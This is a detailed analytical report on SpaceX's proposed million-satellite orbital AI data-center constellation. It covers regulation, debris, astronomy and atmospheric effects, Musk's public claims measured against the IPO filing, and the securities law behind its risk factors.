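The FAA judges a launch mainly by how many people outside the project it could hurt. For every way the flight could fail, the operator multiplies the probability of the failure by the number of people it would probably kill or seriously injure, and then adds up the results:

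expected casualties = Σ (probability of failure × people killed or seriously injured)

The total expected number of casualties may not exceed 1 in 10,000 for a launch, and the same limit applies separately to a reentry. These limits are strict for a rocket that flies a few times a year, but at 10,000 flights a year, Starships that only just met both would cause about two casualties a year on average. SpaceX would therefore probably have to do much better than the rule requires.

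Environmental reviews also limit the number of flights. In May 2025 the FAA approved up to 25 Starship launches a year at Starbase, five times the previous limit. Reviews for two launch sites in Florida covered 44 and 76 a year. The total of 145 launches a year would be enough for about 1.5 gigawatts of compute. SpaceX would need about seven times as many launches for the ten gigawatts a year it called "commercially attractive". Increases beyond the reviewed numbers would require new reviews, which opponents can challenge in court.

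SpaceX also needs a waiver from the FAA for Starship to return to its launch site. A ship returning to Starbase from orbit approaches from the west, over Mexico, so if it broke up, the wreckage could fall on land. The Space Shuttle Columbia scattered debris across Texas and Louisiana when it broke up in 2003, though the debris hurt nobody on the ground. The FAA can waive a rule if doing so is in the public interest and does not endanger people or property. The agency must have permitted at least one return, because the tower at Starbase caught a ship in November. Permission for routine returns, many times a day, is a much bigger request. Without such returns, SpaceX could not achieve the rapid reuse its AI satellites depend on.

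After a serious failure, the FAA requires an investigation. The company usually leads it, and the rocket can't fly again until the FAA accepts the findings or decides that it can fly safely in the meantime. Starship's first flight, in April 2023, wrecked its launch pad. The investigation produced 63 corrective actions, and the second flight came seven months after the first. Falcon 9, with its much longer record, was flying again about two weeks after an upper stage failed in July 2024.

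At 27 launches a day, a two-week pause would delay about 380 flights carrying 3.8 gigawatts of compute. If 1% of launches failed, another failure would occur before the first investigation had ended. SpaceX could reach its full launch rate only if the FAA treated rockets more like airliners, which usually keep flying while investigators study a crash.

### The application for a million satellites

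SpaceX applied to the FCC on January 30, 2026, three days before it acquired xAI. In its notice accepting the application, the FCC (2026) quoted SpaceX's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". On the scale devised by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, a Type II civilization uses the entire energy output of its star. A million satellites of 100 kilowatts each would turn about one part in four quadrillion of the Sun's output into electricity.

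SpaceX asked for approval to operate one million satellites, about 59 times as many as were already in orbit. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) cited a European Space Agency count of 16,910.

SpaceX proposed altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. Some satellites would be in Sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, according to isstracker.pl's *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation*. The second group would pass through the Earth's shadow on nearly every orbit, so those satellites would need larger batteries or have to stop computing in the dark. They would also go through many more thermal cycles.

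SpaceX gave no launch schedule or cost estimate, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Files FCC Plan for Up to One Million Orbital AI Data‑Center*, and asked to be excused from the FCC's usual deadlines. These require an operator to launch half of a constellation within six years and all of it within nine, so that companies cannot hold radio frequencies they are not using. SpaceX also asked for an exemption that would let it dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere.

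Amazon, which is building a competitor to Starlink, objected. So did Viasat and WISPA, an association of wireless internet providers. All three warned of radio interference, and Amazon and Viasat also cited the risk of collisions and debris. The American Astronomical Society objected because of the effects on astronomy. NASA made suggestions, which SpaceX called productive.

In its March reply to competitors, SpaceX (2026) accused them of recycling "the same tired arguments" and of a "fundamental failure of reading comprehension". It mainly argued that the satellites would communicate almost entirely by laser, which cannot interfere with radio, and would use radio only as a limited backup. SpaceX was not asking for exclusive use of any frequency or orbit.

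This is a good answer on interference. It also weakens the case for strict deadlines, since a system that barely uses the radio spectrum does little to keep others out of it. But lasers don't prevent collisions or make satellites harder to see. Competitors have an obvious commercial interest in slowing SpaceX down, but their concerns about crowding were not only tactical. In its comments, the Secure World Foundation raised similar questions about all the applications for orbital data centers, including those from SpaceX's rivals.

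### What the FCC approved

The FCC approved the constellation on November 25, as Smith (2026) reported in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The FCC set four deadlines. The last column shows how fast SpaceX would have to add satellites between deadlines, not counting replacements.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Average added per day |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | |
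| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

The schedule is much looser than the FCC's usual one and matches the ITU's. Under the ITU's rules, an operator has seven years from its filing to put a first satellite into service. It must then deploy 10% of the constellation within two years, half within five and all of it within seven. The ITU keeps the international register of frequencies but does not license satellites. Operators that miss its deadlines can lose their rights to part of a system.

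SpaceX should meet the first deadline easily if it launches satellites in 2027 or 2028, but the later ones are much harder. If the satellites last five years, none launched by the 2035 deadline will still be working in November 2040. SpaceX would have to launch the whole million in the five years between, about 550 a day, and then keep up that rate to replace satellites as they wear out. At one ton each, that takes five or six Starship flights a day. When an operator misses a deadline, the FCC has usually cut its authorization to the number of satellites already in orbit, so SpaceX could fall far short and still keep a large system.

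The approved orbits run from 500 to 1,002 kilometers, and the upper limit is about half the maximum altitude in the application, as EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026) noted. The lower ceiling keeps the satellites out of most of the inner radiation belt.

The permit also restricts radio use. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX may use two radio bands only for backup and emergency control of its satellites. It gets no protection from other operators' interference and must immediately stop any transmission that causes harmful interference. These limits are modest for a satellite with working lasers, which it would use instead of radio, but a satellite whose lasers have failed might need the radio link to receive an order to avoid a collision.

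The FCC put off a decision on SpaceX's request to dispose of satellites in ways other than bringing them back into the atmosphere. Until it decides, SpaceX has to plan on bringing them all back. The higher the satellites fly, the more propellant they need to come back, which adds to their mass.

The FCC had been more cautious with Starlink. SpaceX asked for 29,988 second-generation satellites, and the FCC approved them in batches of 7,500. When it approved the second batch, the agency wrote that "we proceed incrementally here", according to SpaceNews' *FCC approves 7,500 additional Starlink satellites*. It then authorized a million AI satellites at once, with reports due twice a year.

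The FCC had changed its rules in between. In July it set clear criteria for deciding when an application serves the public interest, dropped many older requirements and began requiring operators to share their satellites' location data (FCC, 2026). The commissioners approved the new rules 3–0 despite objections from the House Science Committee, according to Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026).

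An outright refusal by the FCC is now the least likely of the permit problems SpaceX described. The agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, has called the project part of America's lead in "Super Intelligence". The decision is not quite final, because the FCC's staff issued it on the commissioners' behalf and opponents have 30 days to ask the commissioners to review it. After that, they can go to court.

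SpaceX will still need permission from other countries, because the AI satellites would reach most users through Starlink, which needs a license in each country where it serves customers. A government that objected to the constellation could use that license as leverage. In June 2025, the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act that would set rules on debris and light pollution for foreign operators that serve European customers.

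### Collisions and cascading debris

SpaceX warned investors that its satellites could collide with other objects, and that the debris could go on to cause more collisions. At orbital speeds, even small fragments do great damage. Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, calculated the energy of a one-kilogram object hitting a satellite at ten kilometers per second:

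½ × 1 kg × (10,000 m/s)² = 5 × 10⁷ joules

That is about as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. Low orbit already holds more than a million pieces of debris between one and ten centimeters across, most of them too small to track from the ground.

A collision between two large satellites can create thousands of pieces of debris. In 2009 an American communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a dead Russian satellite at an altitude of nearly 800 kilometers, leaving about 2,000 fragments large enough to track. If collisions create debris faster than the atmosphere removes it, each collision makes the next more likely. This is called the Kessler syndrome, after the NASA scientist Donald Kessler. It would probably develop over decades, but operators would lose more satellites every year and have no practical way to clean up the orbit.

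The collision risk grows faster than the number of satellites. Among N objects there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs that could collide, so 59 times as many satellites means about 3,500 times as many pairs. Operators reduce the risk by placing satellites in orderly lanes and steering around predicted close approaches. SpaceX's satellites steer automatically and made about 144,000 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to the end of May 2025, or roughly 40 per satellite a year. At the same rate, a million satellites would make 40 million maneuvers a year, more than one every second.

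SpaceX has a strong record of avoiding collisions. It operates more than half of all satellites, and none is known to have hit another satellite. Most operators steer a satellite away when the chance of a collision reaches about 1 in 10,000, but Starlink satellites do so at about 3 in 10 million.

That record depends on satellites being able to steer. Under the rules in force when SpaceX applied, the FCC wanted each satellite to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object while in orbit, and it let operators count the risk as zero while the satellite could maneuver. Nearly all the collision risk in such a plan comes from satellites that have failed. If 1% of a million satellites lost control, 10,000 would be drifting in orbit, more than the number of Starlink satellites SpaceX had when it went public.

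Thin air slows a dead satellite at 500 kilometers enough to bring it down within several years, but at 1,000 kilometers it can stay up for centuries. In January 2026, SpaceX announced that it would move about 4,400 Starlink satellites from 550 kilometers down to about 480, where there is less debris and failed satellites fall out of orbit sooner. All the orbits approved for the AI satellites are higher than that, so debris from those satellites would pass through Starlink's orbits on its way down. A bad collision could therefore damage the Starlink business, which earns most of SpaceX's profit.

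### The effect on the night sky

Marcy's paper, from March 2026, is mainly about how data centers in orbit would look from the ground. He began with the power supply. A five-gigawatt data center with solar cells of 25% efficiency needs:

5 × 10⁹ W ÷ (1,361 W/m² × 0.25) ≈ 15 square kilometers

That is a square almost four kilometers on a side, with about 140,000 times the area of the solar panels on a recent Starlink satellite. Marcy assumed that brightness rises in proportion to area. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where lower numbers are brighter, and a 140,000-fold increase in brightness lowers the magnitude by about 13. Starlink satellites have magnitudes of about 6 to 7.5, around the limit of what the eye can see, so the giant arrays would reach about −7 to −5.5, several times brighter than Venus.

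At an altitude of 550 kilometers, a four-kilometer array would look nearly as wide as the Moon. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the arrays would form a north-south line across the sky and stay visible for about 90 minutes after sunset and before sunrise. Marcy wrote in his summary that they would block stars for minutes at a time, but in the body of the paper he wrote several seconds. Even that seems too long, because an object moving at 7.6 kilometers per second covers four kilometers in about half a second.

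The larger problem is that SpaceX does not plan to build anything like this. From the ground, one of its 75-meter satellites at 550 kilometers would look about one-seventieth as wide as the Moon, which the eye would see as a point at most.

Marcy's method still gives a useful estimate for satellites of this size. To supply AI1's peak of 150 kilowatts at the same efficiency, a satellite needs about 440 square meters of solar cells, roughly four times the area on a Starlink satellite. That would make it about 1.6 magnitudes brighter, or around magnitude 4.4 to 5.9. People could see it without a telescope from a dark place, but not from most cities. SpaceX might make it dimmer with dark coatings or by tilting the panels, as it has with Starlink.

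With a million satellites, the number matters more than the brightness of each one. If all of them flew in dawn-dusk orbits at 550 kilometers, about one in eight, or around 125,000, would be above the horizon at sunset for someone directly under their path. By comparison, a person can see a few thousand stars on a clear, dark night. Most of the satellites would be low in the sky and fainter because of the distance, and nearly all would have set by midnight, except at high latitudes. Astronomers would still lose much of the twilight, when they search for asteroids close to the Sun.

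The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the FCC's approval, Smith reported, and argued that the decision would undermine decades of federal spending on telescopes. The society had urged the FCC to consider effects on astronomy and the environment because no other licensing agency can, but the FCC said those effects are outside its jurisdiction. Unless Congress or a court changes the FCC's responsibilities, these objections pose less regulatory risk to SpaceX than their seriousness would suggest.

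### Burning satellites and rocket exhaust

Old satellites burn up at altitudes of roughly 50 to 80 kilometers, and much of their aluminum turns into fine particles of aluminum oxide. These can drift down into the ozone layer over years or decades. In 2023, Daniel Murphy of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported on samples they had taken from aircraft in the stratosphere. About 10% of the larger sulfuric acid particles there already contained metals from burned-up spacecraft.

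If SpaceX's constellation had a million one-ton satellites that each lasted five years, 200,000 tons would fall back into the atmosphere every year, probably more than ten times the mass of natural meteors and dust. In 2024, José Ferreira and colleagues at the University of Southern California estimated that a 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of aluminum oxide when it burns up. At that ratio, the constellation would leave 24,000 tons a year.

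In a 2025 study, Christopher Maloney and colleagues simulated a smaller amount, 10,000 tons of aluminum oxide a year, and found temperature changes of up to about 1.5 °C in parts of the middle and upper atmosphere and changes in the winds around the poles. Aluminum oxide may also speed up the reactions by which chlorine destroys ozone, but scientists do not yet know by how much. This evidence is reason for concern about 24,000 tons a year, but it does not show how much harm that amount would do.

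Rocket exhaust is a separate problem. Kerosene rockets such as Falcon 9 leave soot in the stratosphere, where it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. Solid-fuel boosters release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Laura Revell of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and colleagues estimated in 2025 that about 2,000 launches a year, with the mix of rockets then in use, would thin the ozone layer by about 0.3% worldwide.

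Starship burns methane, so it releases no chlorine and probably less soot than a kerosene rocket of the same size. But it is far larger than most of the rockets in that study, and SpaceX's full goal would require five times as many launches. About two-fifths of its exhaust by mass is water vapor, which is scarce in the stratosphere and traps heat there. Scientists have rarely measured the exhaust of large methane rockets at high altitude.

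The FAA considers environmental effects when it licenses launches, but it reviews them mostly one site at a time. If later research shows serious damage to the ozone layer, governments may limit launches after SpaceX has already built the factories and launch pads. A constellation that needs 200,000 new satellites a year would shrink quickly if launches stopped.

### Liability and the case for more oversight

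SpaceX also warned that governments might make satellite operators strictly liable for damage, meaning they would have to pay even if they had done nothing wrong. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a country that launches an object must already pay, regardless of fault, for any harm the object does on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. For damage in orbit, the country pays only if it or its operators were at fault.

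Fault is hard to prove when two satellites collide, and usually impossible to prove when an untracked fragment destroys one. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove it. The rule would cost SpaceX more than anyone else, since it would own nearly every satellite in orbit. A single collision could lead to claims for years as the fragments hit other spacecraft. Insurers might cover these claims, but SpaceX's cost estimates do not include the premiums. One benefit of the rule is that operators would pay for risks they now impose on others for free.

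*Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, argued that the problem is wider than debris. The FCC handles spectrum, the FAA handles launches and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration protects the government's own satellite systems, but nobody checks whether a company's claims about a new space technology are realistic. Tokos worried that a company could use the "illusion of a solution" to justify a high share price and gain power over its competitors. She called for a task force of US agencies to examine feasibility, environmental effects and competition together, and for more work with other countries.

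The FCC's decision five months later supports her point about divided responsibility, because the agency approved a million satellites while declining to consider their effects on astronomy or the atmosphere. Her technical argument is weaker, because it considers a single large data center, while SpaceX plans to divide the work among many small satellites. She cited a calculation that one orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square meters) of radiators. At 57 °C, radiators of that size could cool about 240 megawatts of computers, roughly 2,000 times the average load of one AI1.

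It is also not clear that regulators should judge whether a business idea will work. The FCC could easily have dismissed Starlink as unrealistic when SpaceX proposed it in 2016, since earlier attempts at satellite internet from low orbit had ended in bankruptcy. Investors can bear the cost of a failed idea, but debris and pollution harm other people, so the case for government review is much stronger there.

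SpaceX's collision-avoidance record is a partial answer to that case. The company has shown that one operator can steer thousands of satellites safely, and it publishes their predicted positions so that others can avoid them. The FCC's new data-sharing rule places a similar duty on other operators. But SpaceX built this record with about 1% as many satellites as it now has permission to launch, and increasingly at altitudes where dead satellites soon fall out of orbit.

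Tokos pointed out that Starlink's main rivals, OneWeb and Amazon Leo, already depend on SpaceX for launches. SpaceX told investors that it might launch its own payloads ahead of its customers'. If orbital data centers succeed, other companies that want to build them may have to buy launches from SpaceX, a competitor already ahead of them.

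## Musk's public claims set beside the filing

SpaceX's warnings made news in April largely because Musk had spoken much more confidently about the same plan. Reuters called the filing "a far more cautious assessment" than he had given in public. The Next Web wrote that the filing contradicted him, and Gizmodo called it a flip-flop. Whether the filing was a reversal depends on Musk's exact words and when he said them, and other people slightly altered several of his statements when repeating them.

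### From Davos to the merger

Musk made his best-known claim in January 2026 in Davos, Switzerland, speaking with Larry Fink, the chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock. Fink asked whether satellites could send solar power back to Earth or would use it in space, for example in AI data centers. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Musk replied that building solar-powered AI data centers in space was "a no-brainer". He argued that a solar panel produces five times as much energy there as on Earth, and that a radiator pointed away from the Sun cools very efficiently. He said space would be the lowest-cost place to put AI "within two years, maybe three, three at the latest", which means by January 2028 or, at the latest, January 2029.

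The Next Web reported this as a claim that AI in space was "achievable" within two to three years. Musk's actual forecast was about cost, and it was bolder, because a data center in orbit could work for years before it became cheaper than one on the ground. The Next Web also reported that he predicted at Davos that orbit would hold more AI capacity than Earth within five years. That prediction is not in the Forum's transcript, though he said something similar in an interview two weeks later.

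On February 2, Musk announced on SpaceX's website that the company was acquiring xAI. He wrote that in the long term "space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale" (Fortune, 2026) and repeated his estimate that orbit would be cheapest within two to three years. He also explained the calculation behind the 100-gigawatt goal, which SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reproduced almost word for word. He claimed the satellites would add this capacity "with no ongoing operational or maintenance needs".

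In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, Van Berkel dates this calculation and the cost estimate to October 2025, probably by mistake. The sentences he quotes match the February merger announcement, and Via Satellite (2026) found the million-ton projection in the application SpaceX had sent to the FCC three days before that announcement. Musk may have made the same argument in the autumn in different words.

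Musk also made a milder maintenance claim in the announcement, writing that the satellites would have "little operating or maintenance costs", according to Telecompetitor. SpaceX used nearly the same phrase in its FCC application.

On February 5, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe, Musk said that space would be the most economical place for AI in 36 months, "but probably closer to 30 months" (Fortune, 2026). That means August 2028 to February 2029. In about two weeks, his earliest date had slipped by seven months and his latest by one. He also predicted that in five years SpaceX would launch more AI compute each year than the cumulative total on Earth, according to eWeek's *In 30 Months, the Cheapest Place for AI Will Be Space*.

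### During the share sale and after it

SpaceX released a 30-minute video on June 8, four days before its shares began trading. In it, Musk presented the design of the AI1 satellite and his plans for Starship and Terafab, as Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026) reported. According to PitchBook's *Countdown to launch* (2026), the timing was unusual because SpaceX was in the "quiet period" before its IPO, when companies normally say little publicly beyond what is in the prospectus.

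Musk called the AI satellite "much simpler than a Starlink satellite" because it doesn't need complicated antennas to serve customers on the ground. He said "there is not some magic that is necessary, that doesn't exist", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk reveals his grand ambitions for SpaceX ahead of IPO*. He did not consider the project "a super hard problem compared to the things we already do".

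The Miami Herald, citing NPR, also reported a target of deploying one gigawatt a year by the end of 2027. At AI1's average of 120 kilowatts, that is about 8,300 satellites a year. At 70 kilowatts per ton, those satellites would weigh about 14,300 tons and fill 143 Starships, or one launch every two and a half days. Starship flew four times between January and early December 2026. The target is more plausible if it refers to the output of SpaceX's satellite factory in Bastrop, Texas, where Musk expected meaningful production by the end of 2027.

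Other executives were more careful with investors that month. Akash Sriram of Reuters reported that Gwynne Shotwell and Bret Johnsen described the first satellites, due in late 2027, as demonstrators to test the technology before any wider commercial rollout. SpaceX's "as early as 2028" could refer to demonstrators or a commercial service. One person who attended the presentations thought the 2028 date allowed for delays to Starship or satellite production.

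Since the IPO, Musk has kept to his long-term figures. In August, he told investors that he expected to launch well over a million tons a year. The company's most concrete recent forecast is probably for data centers on the ground. On its October 20 earnings call, SpaceX said it was confident of adding ten gigawatts of compute in 2027, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). At AI1's weight, putting that much in orbit would take about 1,430 Starship flights in one year, so nearly all of it would have to go into ordinary data centers.

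SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the filing in April, or to Sriram's about the investor presentations in June. Musk came closest to answering in the June video, after critics had seized on the words "unproven technologies". He argued that SpaceX had already developed, for Starlink, much of the technology it needed for orbital data centers.

### Where the claims and the filing conflict

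The table compares Musk's main claims with what SpaceX wrote in its June 1 amendment.

| Subject | Musk | SpaceX's filing | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Orbit will be the cheapest place for AI | Orbit can "eventually" cost less than the ground | Differ in confidence |
| Date of lowest cost | Between January 2028 and February 2029 | First satellites "as early as 2028" | Contradict for January 2028; hard to reconcile for early 2029 |
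| Date of large-scale computing | By 2031, more launched each year than the total on Earth | Timeline may be "difficult or impossible to determine" | Differ strongly in confidence |
| Maintenance | "No ongoing operational or maintenance needs" | Hard to repair; SpaceX must keep launching replacements | Contradict |
| Scale | A million tons and 100 gigawatts a year | The same figures | Compatible |
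| Difficulty | Not "a super hard problem" for SpaceX | "An incredibly difficult technical challenge" that only SpaceX can solve soon | Differ in emphasis |
| Certainty | "A no-brainer"; "obviously the only way to scale" | "May not achieve commercial viability" | Differ in confidence |

The difference in certainty between Musk's claims and the filing got the most attention in April, but the two don't contradict each other, because someone who thinks a plan has a 90% chance of success can honestly call it a good idea and also warn that it may fail. SpaceX agreed with Musk that computing has to move to space in the long run. It called the Sun "the only truly scalable solution" to the energy shortage on Earth and described moving AI into orbit as "the logical path forward", but it was less sure that the move would be profitable.

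The conflict over dates is more serious. Musk's earliest date would require orbit to be the cheapest place for AI by January 2028, when SpaceX expected to have launched demonstrators at most. His latest date leaves about a year after the first deployment. In that year, SpaceX would also have to make Starship fully reusable, which the company itself says is necessary for large numbers of AI satellites to make economic sense.

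Musk might have meant only that one more kilowatt of computing would cost less in orbit than on the ground. That would be easier to achieve because it would not require a large constellation. But it would still require cheap launches and satellites, and the cost estimates for both depend on SpaceX making and flying them in large numbers.

SpaceX was also much less willing than Musk to give a date for the larger system. In its full risk factor, it described both the timeline for orbital AI compute at scale and the launch rate required as "difficult or impossible to determine". Musk had predicted in February that by about 2031 SpaceX would be launching more computing every year than existed on Earth. SpaceX put demand for computing in the United States alone at 62 gigawatts in 2025, so Musk's prediction could well mean launching more than 100 gigawatts a year by 2031. He had therefore given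 a date for something at least as large as the goal for which SpaceX later said it might be unable to give one.

Musk's claim of "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs" contradicts the filing most directly. Technicians would not visit the satellites because they could not reach them, but somebody would still have to operate the fleet. SpaceX reported that its Starlink satellites made more than 1,000 automated maneuvers a day in 2025 to avoid collisions. It also wrote that it "must periodically launch replacement satellites". Musk's milder phrase, "little operating or maintenance costs", is defensible if SpaceX counts those replacements as investment.

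Musk's public claims and the filing agree on launching up to 100 gigawatts a year but differ beyond that. In the merger announcement, Musk saw a path to launching a terawatt a year from Earth, ten times the filing's goal. He imagined a Starship leaving every hour with 200 tons. That comes to 1.75 million tons a year, or 175 gigawatts, so a terawatt would take nearly six launches an hour. SpaceX told investors that a presence on the Moon would "enable terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth". Earlier, at Davos, Musk had spoken of "hundreds of terawatts a year". By the figure he gave there for American electricity use, 100 terawatts would be 200 times the country's average consumption.

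The statements about difficulty can be reconciled, because Musk said the problem was not very hard *for SpaceX*, and SpaceX wrote that developing AI satellites would be "easier for us than for anyone else". Musk's remark that the project needs nothing that "doesn't exist" is harder to reconcile with the filing's mention of "technologies that do not exist", though that phrase covered five projects at once and may not refer to the satellites.

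The filing matches or goes beyond some of Musk's boldest public claims. At Davos he said full reusability would cut the cost of reaching orbit by a factor of 100, to under $100 a pound, or about $220 a kilogram. SpaceX gave investors a lower target of $185 a kilogram or less. It also repeated his fivefold figure for solar power.

### The same contrast inside the prospectus

Like Musk's public claims, parts of the prospectus contrast with its risk factors. SpaceX told investors on page 9 that it had "already solved the hardest part" of developing AI compute satellites, but warned on page 34 that the effects of space on such AI infrastructure "have not been tested".

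Both statements could be true. SpaceX used "the hardest part" to mean mass production, deployment, running a network of satellites and connecting them by laser, all of which it does with Starlink. It had not yet kept racks of AI processors running in orbit for years or removed more than 100 kilowatts of heat from a single satellite. Those problems may turn out to be easier, but SpaceX gave no evidence that they are, and their difficulty is hard to judge before testing.

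The phrase "in the near term" is harder to defend. SpaceX wrote in the summary that it alone could solve orbital AI compute "at scale in the near term", but in the risk factors it wrote that the timeline for doing this at scale might be impossible to determine. If so, the company has little basis for saying that anyone can do it soon.

The filing's summary and risk factors also differ on suppliers. In the summary, SpaceX wrote that "limited reliance on third-party suppliers" would be key to producing the satellites in large numbers and should let it use the latest AI processors. In the risk factors, it expected to keep buying "a significant portion" of its computing hardware from other companies even after building Terafab. SpaceX may be able to build the spacecraft almost entirely by itself, but it would still depend on other companies for processors.

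Sriram quoted an even stronger claim from the IPO documents, that SpaceX was the only company with "a commercially viable path" to orbital AI compute at scale. The June 1 summary says only that SpaceX is the only company "capable" of building it. The claim Sriram quoted is difficult to reconcile with the filing's warning that orbital AI compute "may not achieve commercial viability". A path can look viable and still fail, but investors could reasonably take "a commercially viable path" to mean that SpaceX had already worked out how to make money.

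SpaceX included both its confident claims and its warnings in the filing's summary, though the confident claims come first and are more specific. In the middle of its case for the satellites, the company wrote that "significant work remains". It included the possibility of commercial failure in "Our Challenges", which begins two pages after the claim about the hardest part.

### Musk's restricted shares

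Musk has a large financial interest in how investors see SpaceX's plans. In the June 1 amendment, SpaceX disclosed that he held 1,302,072,285 restricted shares that would vest, or become fully his, only if he met "certain performance and other conditions". At the IPO price of $135, they would be worth about $176 billion. He can already vote them, with ten votes per share.

The summary does not give the award's performance conditions, which belong in the prospectus's section on executive compensation, so it does not show whether any of the award depends on computing capacity in space. Either way, Musk would benefit from optimism about orbital data centers, because he is SpaceX's largest shareholder and the plan to build them is part of the argument for its share price. That interest is a reason to check his forecasts against other evidence, but it does not show that he doubts them.

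### How Musk's earlier forecasts turned out

Musk has a reputation for setting dates he cannot keep. Dotan (2026), in *SpaceX IPO*, called the orbital data centers a "napkin-sketch concept" and noted that Musk had been predicting for years that Tesla's humanoid robots were two years away. At Davos, Musk again gave a date about two years away, saying he expected Tesla to start selling the robots to the public by the end of 2027.

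His record is more mixed than the reputation suggests:

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of the Falcon Heavy rocket | 2011 | 2013 | Flew in February 2018 |
| Tesla making 500,000 cars a year | 2014 | 2020 | Made about 510,000 in 2020 |
| Internet service from SpaceX satellites | 2015 | About 2020 | Starlink opened to customers in 2020 |
| A giant Tesla battery in South Australia | 2017 | Within 100 days of the contract | Finished on time |
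| More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Missed; a small service began in 2025 |
| Starship in orbit | September 2019 | March 2020 | Reached orbit in September 2026 |
| Starship fully reusable | January 2026 | End of 2026 | One ship recovered by early December, none reflown |

These examples are well known but not a representative sample, so a success rate based on them would be unreliable. Musk also changes his targets before they are due. In 2016 he moved Tesla's goal of 500,000 cars up to 2018. Tesla missed that date but met the original one.

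Still, the projects that missed Musk's dates, Falcon Heavy, robotaxis and Starship, all depended on solving new engineering problems. Falcon Heavy flew about five years late, and Starship reached orbit about six and a half years late. The battery mainly required building and installing equipment that already worked. Starlink is the best counterexample, since SpaceX had to develop cheap satellites and user dishes and still opened the service roughly when Musk said it would.

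The achievements listed in SpaceX's prospectus also count in Musk's favor, because they are good evidence that the company can finish very difficult projects. In 2008, for example, it became the first private company to develop a liquid-fueled rocket and send it to orbit. But the list gives the dates of these achievements without the dates SpaceX originally promised, so it is weak evidence of how well Musk predicts when projects will be finished.

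Michael Monaghan, a portfolio manager at Founder ETFs, told Sriram that orbital data centers might be different from Musk's projects that ran late. He argued that many of those were open-ended problems, while this one is difficult but has limits, which gave him more confidence in the schedule. His argument is reasonable for the satellites, because SpaceX knows how to build spacecraft and engineers can calculate how much solar array and radiator a given number of chips will need.

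This argument is less convincing for Musk's forecast that orbit will offer the lowest cost. That forecast depends on making Starship fully reusable, and the Starship program is already years behind his targets. It also depends on the price of power and data centers on Earth, which SpaceX does not control. If the cost forecast slipped by as much as Starship's first orbit did, Musk's deadline would move from January 2029 to mid-2035.

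## What the warnings do in law and what investors made of them

Every company that sells shares to the public warns that its plans may fail, and some of SpaceX's warnings about data centers in orbit are boilerplate, the standard text that lawyers copy from one filing to the next. Others contain information about this plan that investors could not have found in another company's prospectus.

### The rule behind the risk factors

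The SEC requires companies to disclose risk factors under Item 105 of Regulation S-K, its main rulebook on corporate disclosure. The rule, as published on FindLaw, requires a company to discuss the "material factors" that make its shares "speculative or risky", each under its own heading. In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

The SEC discourages companies from listing risks that any business could face. A company that includes them must put them at the end of the risk section, under the heading "General Risk Factors". The SEC added this requirement in 2020 and hoped it would lead to fewer generic warnings and perhaps a shorter discussion, according to the National Law Review. A review of 88 annual reports filed by early February 2021 found that risk sections were getting longer instead, according to *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure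 Analysis* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

SpaceX did not group its general risks in a separate section at the end of its risk factors. Its warning about a weak world economy, for example, appears between one about network failures and one about accidents, so readers have to pick out the generic risks themselves. One way is to replace "SpaceX" with another space company's name and see whether the warning still holds.

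| Warning that affects orbital AI compute | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration, temperature changes and radiation could damage the hardware | General | Every satellite faces these conditions |
| Satellites could collide with debris | General | All operators in low orbit share this risk |
| Licenses could come late or not at all | General | Every launch company and satellite operator needs them |
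| Spending could exceed estimates | General | True of almost any new product |
| The plan "may not achieve commercial viability" | General | Gives no cause and no probability |
| AI satellites at scale need full Starship reusability | Specific | Names a condition that outsiders can check |
| Satellites will wear out before their computers | Specific | Identifies a cost that data centers on the ground do not have |
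| SpaceX needs far more AI chips than it can get now | Specific | Describes the company's own supply |
| Starship needs a waiver to return to its launch site | Specific | Identifies a legal obstacle that already exists |
| Cheaper energy on Earth or slower growth in AI could remove the need for the satellites | Specific | Names events that would undermine this plan in particular |
| SpaceX may launch its own payloads ahead of customers' | Specific | Reveals a choice that could cost it launch revenue |

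The warning that made headlines in April is one of the general ones. Any company with an unproven product could print it.

Investors can learn more from the specific warnings, but these do not show that SpaceX's managers doubted the plan. Courts give a company more protection when its warnings match a particular forecast, so SpaceX's lawyers had reason to be specific even if its engineers were confident.

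### How a warning protects the company

The main legal threat to a company going public is Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Buyers can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact when it took effect, or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. SpaceX would be liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and banks could defend themselves by showing that they had investigated with reasonable care.

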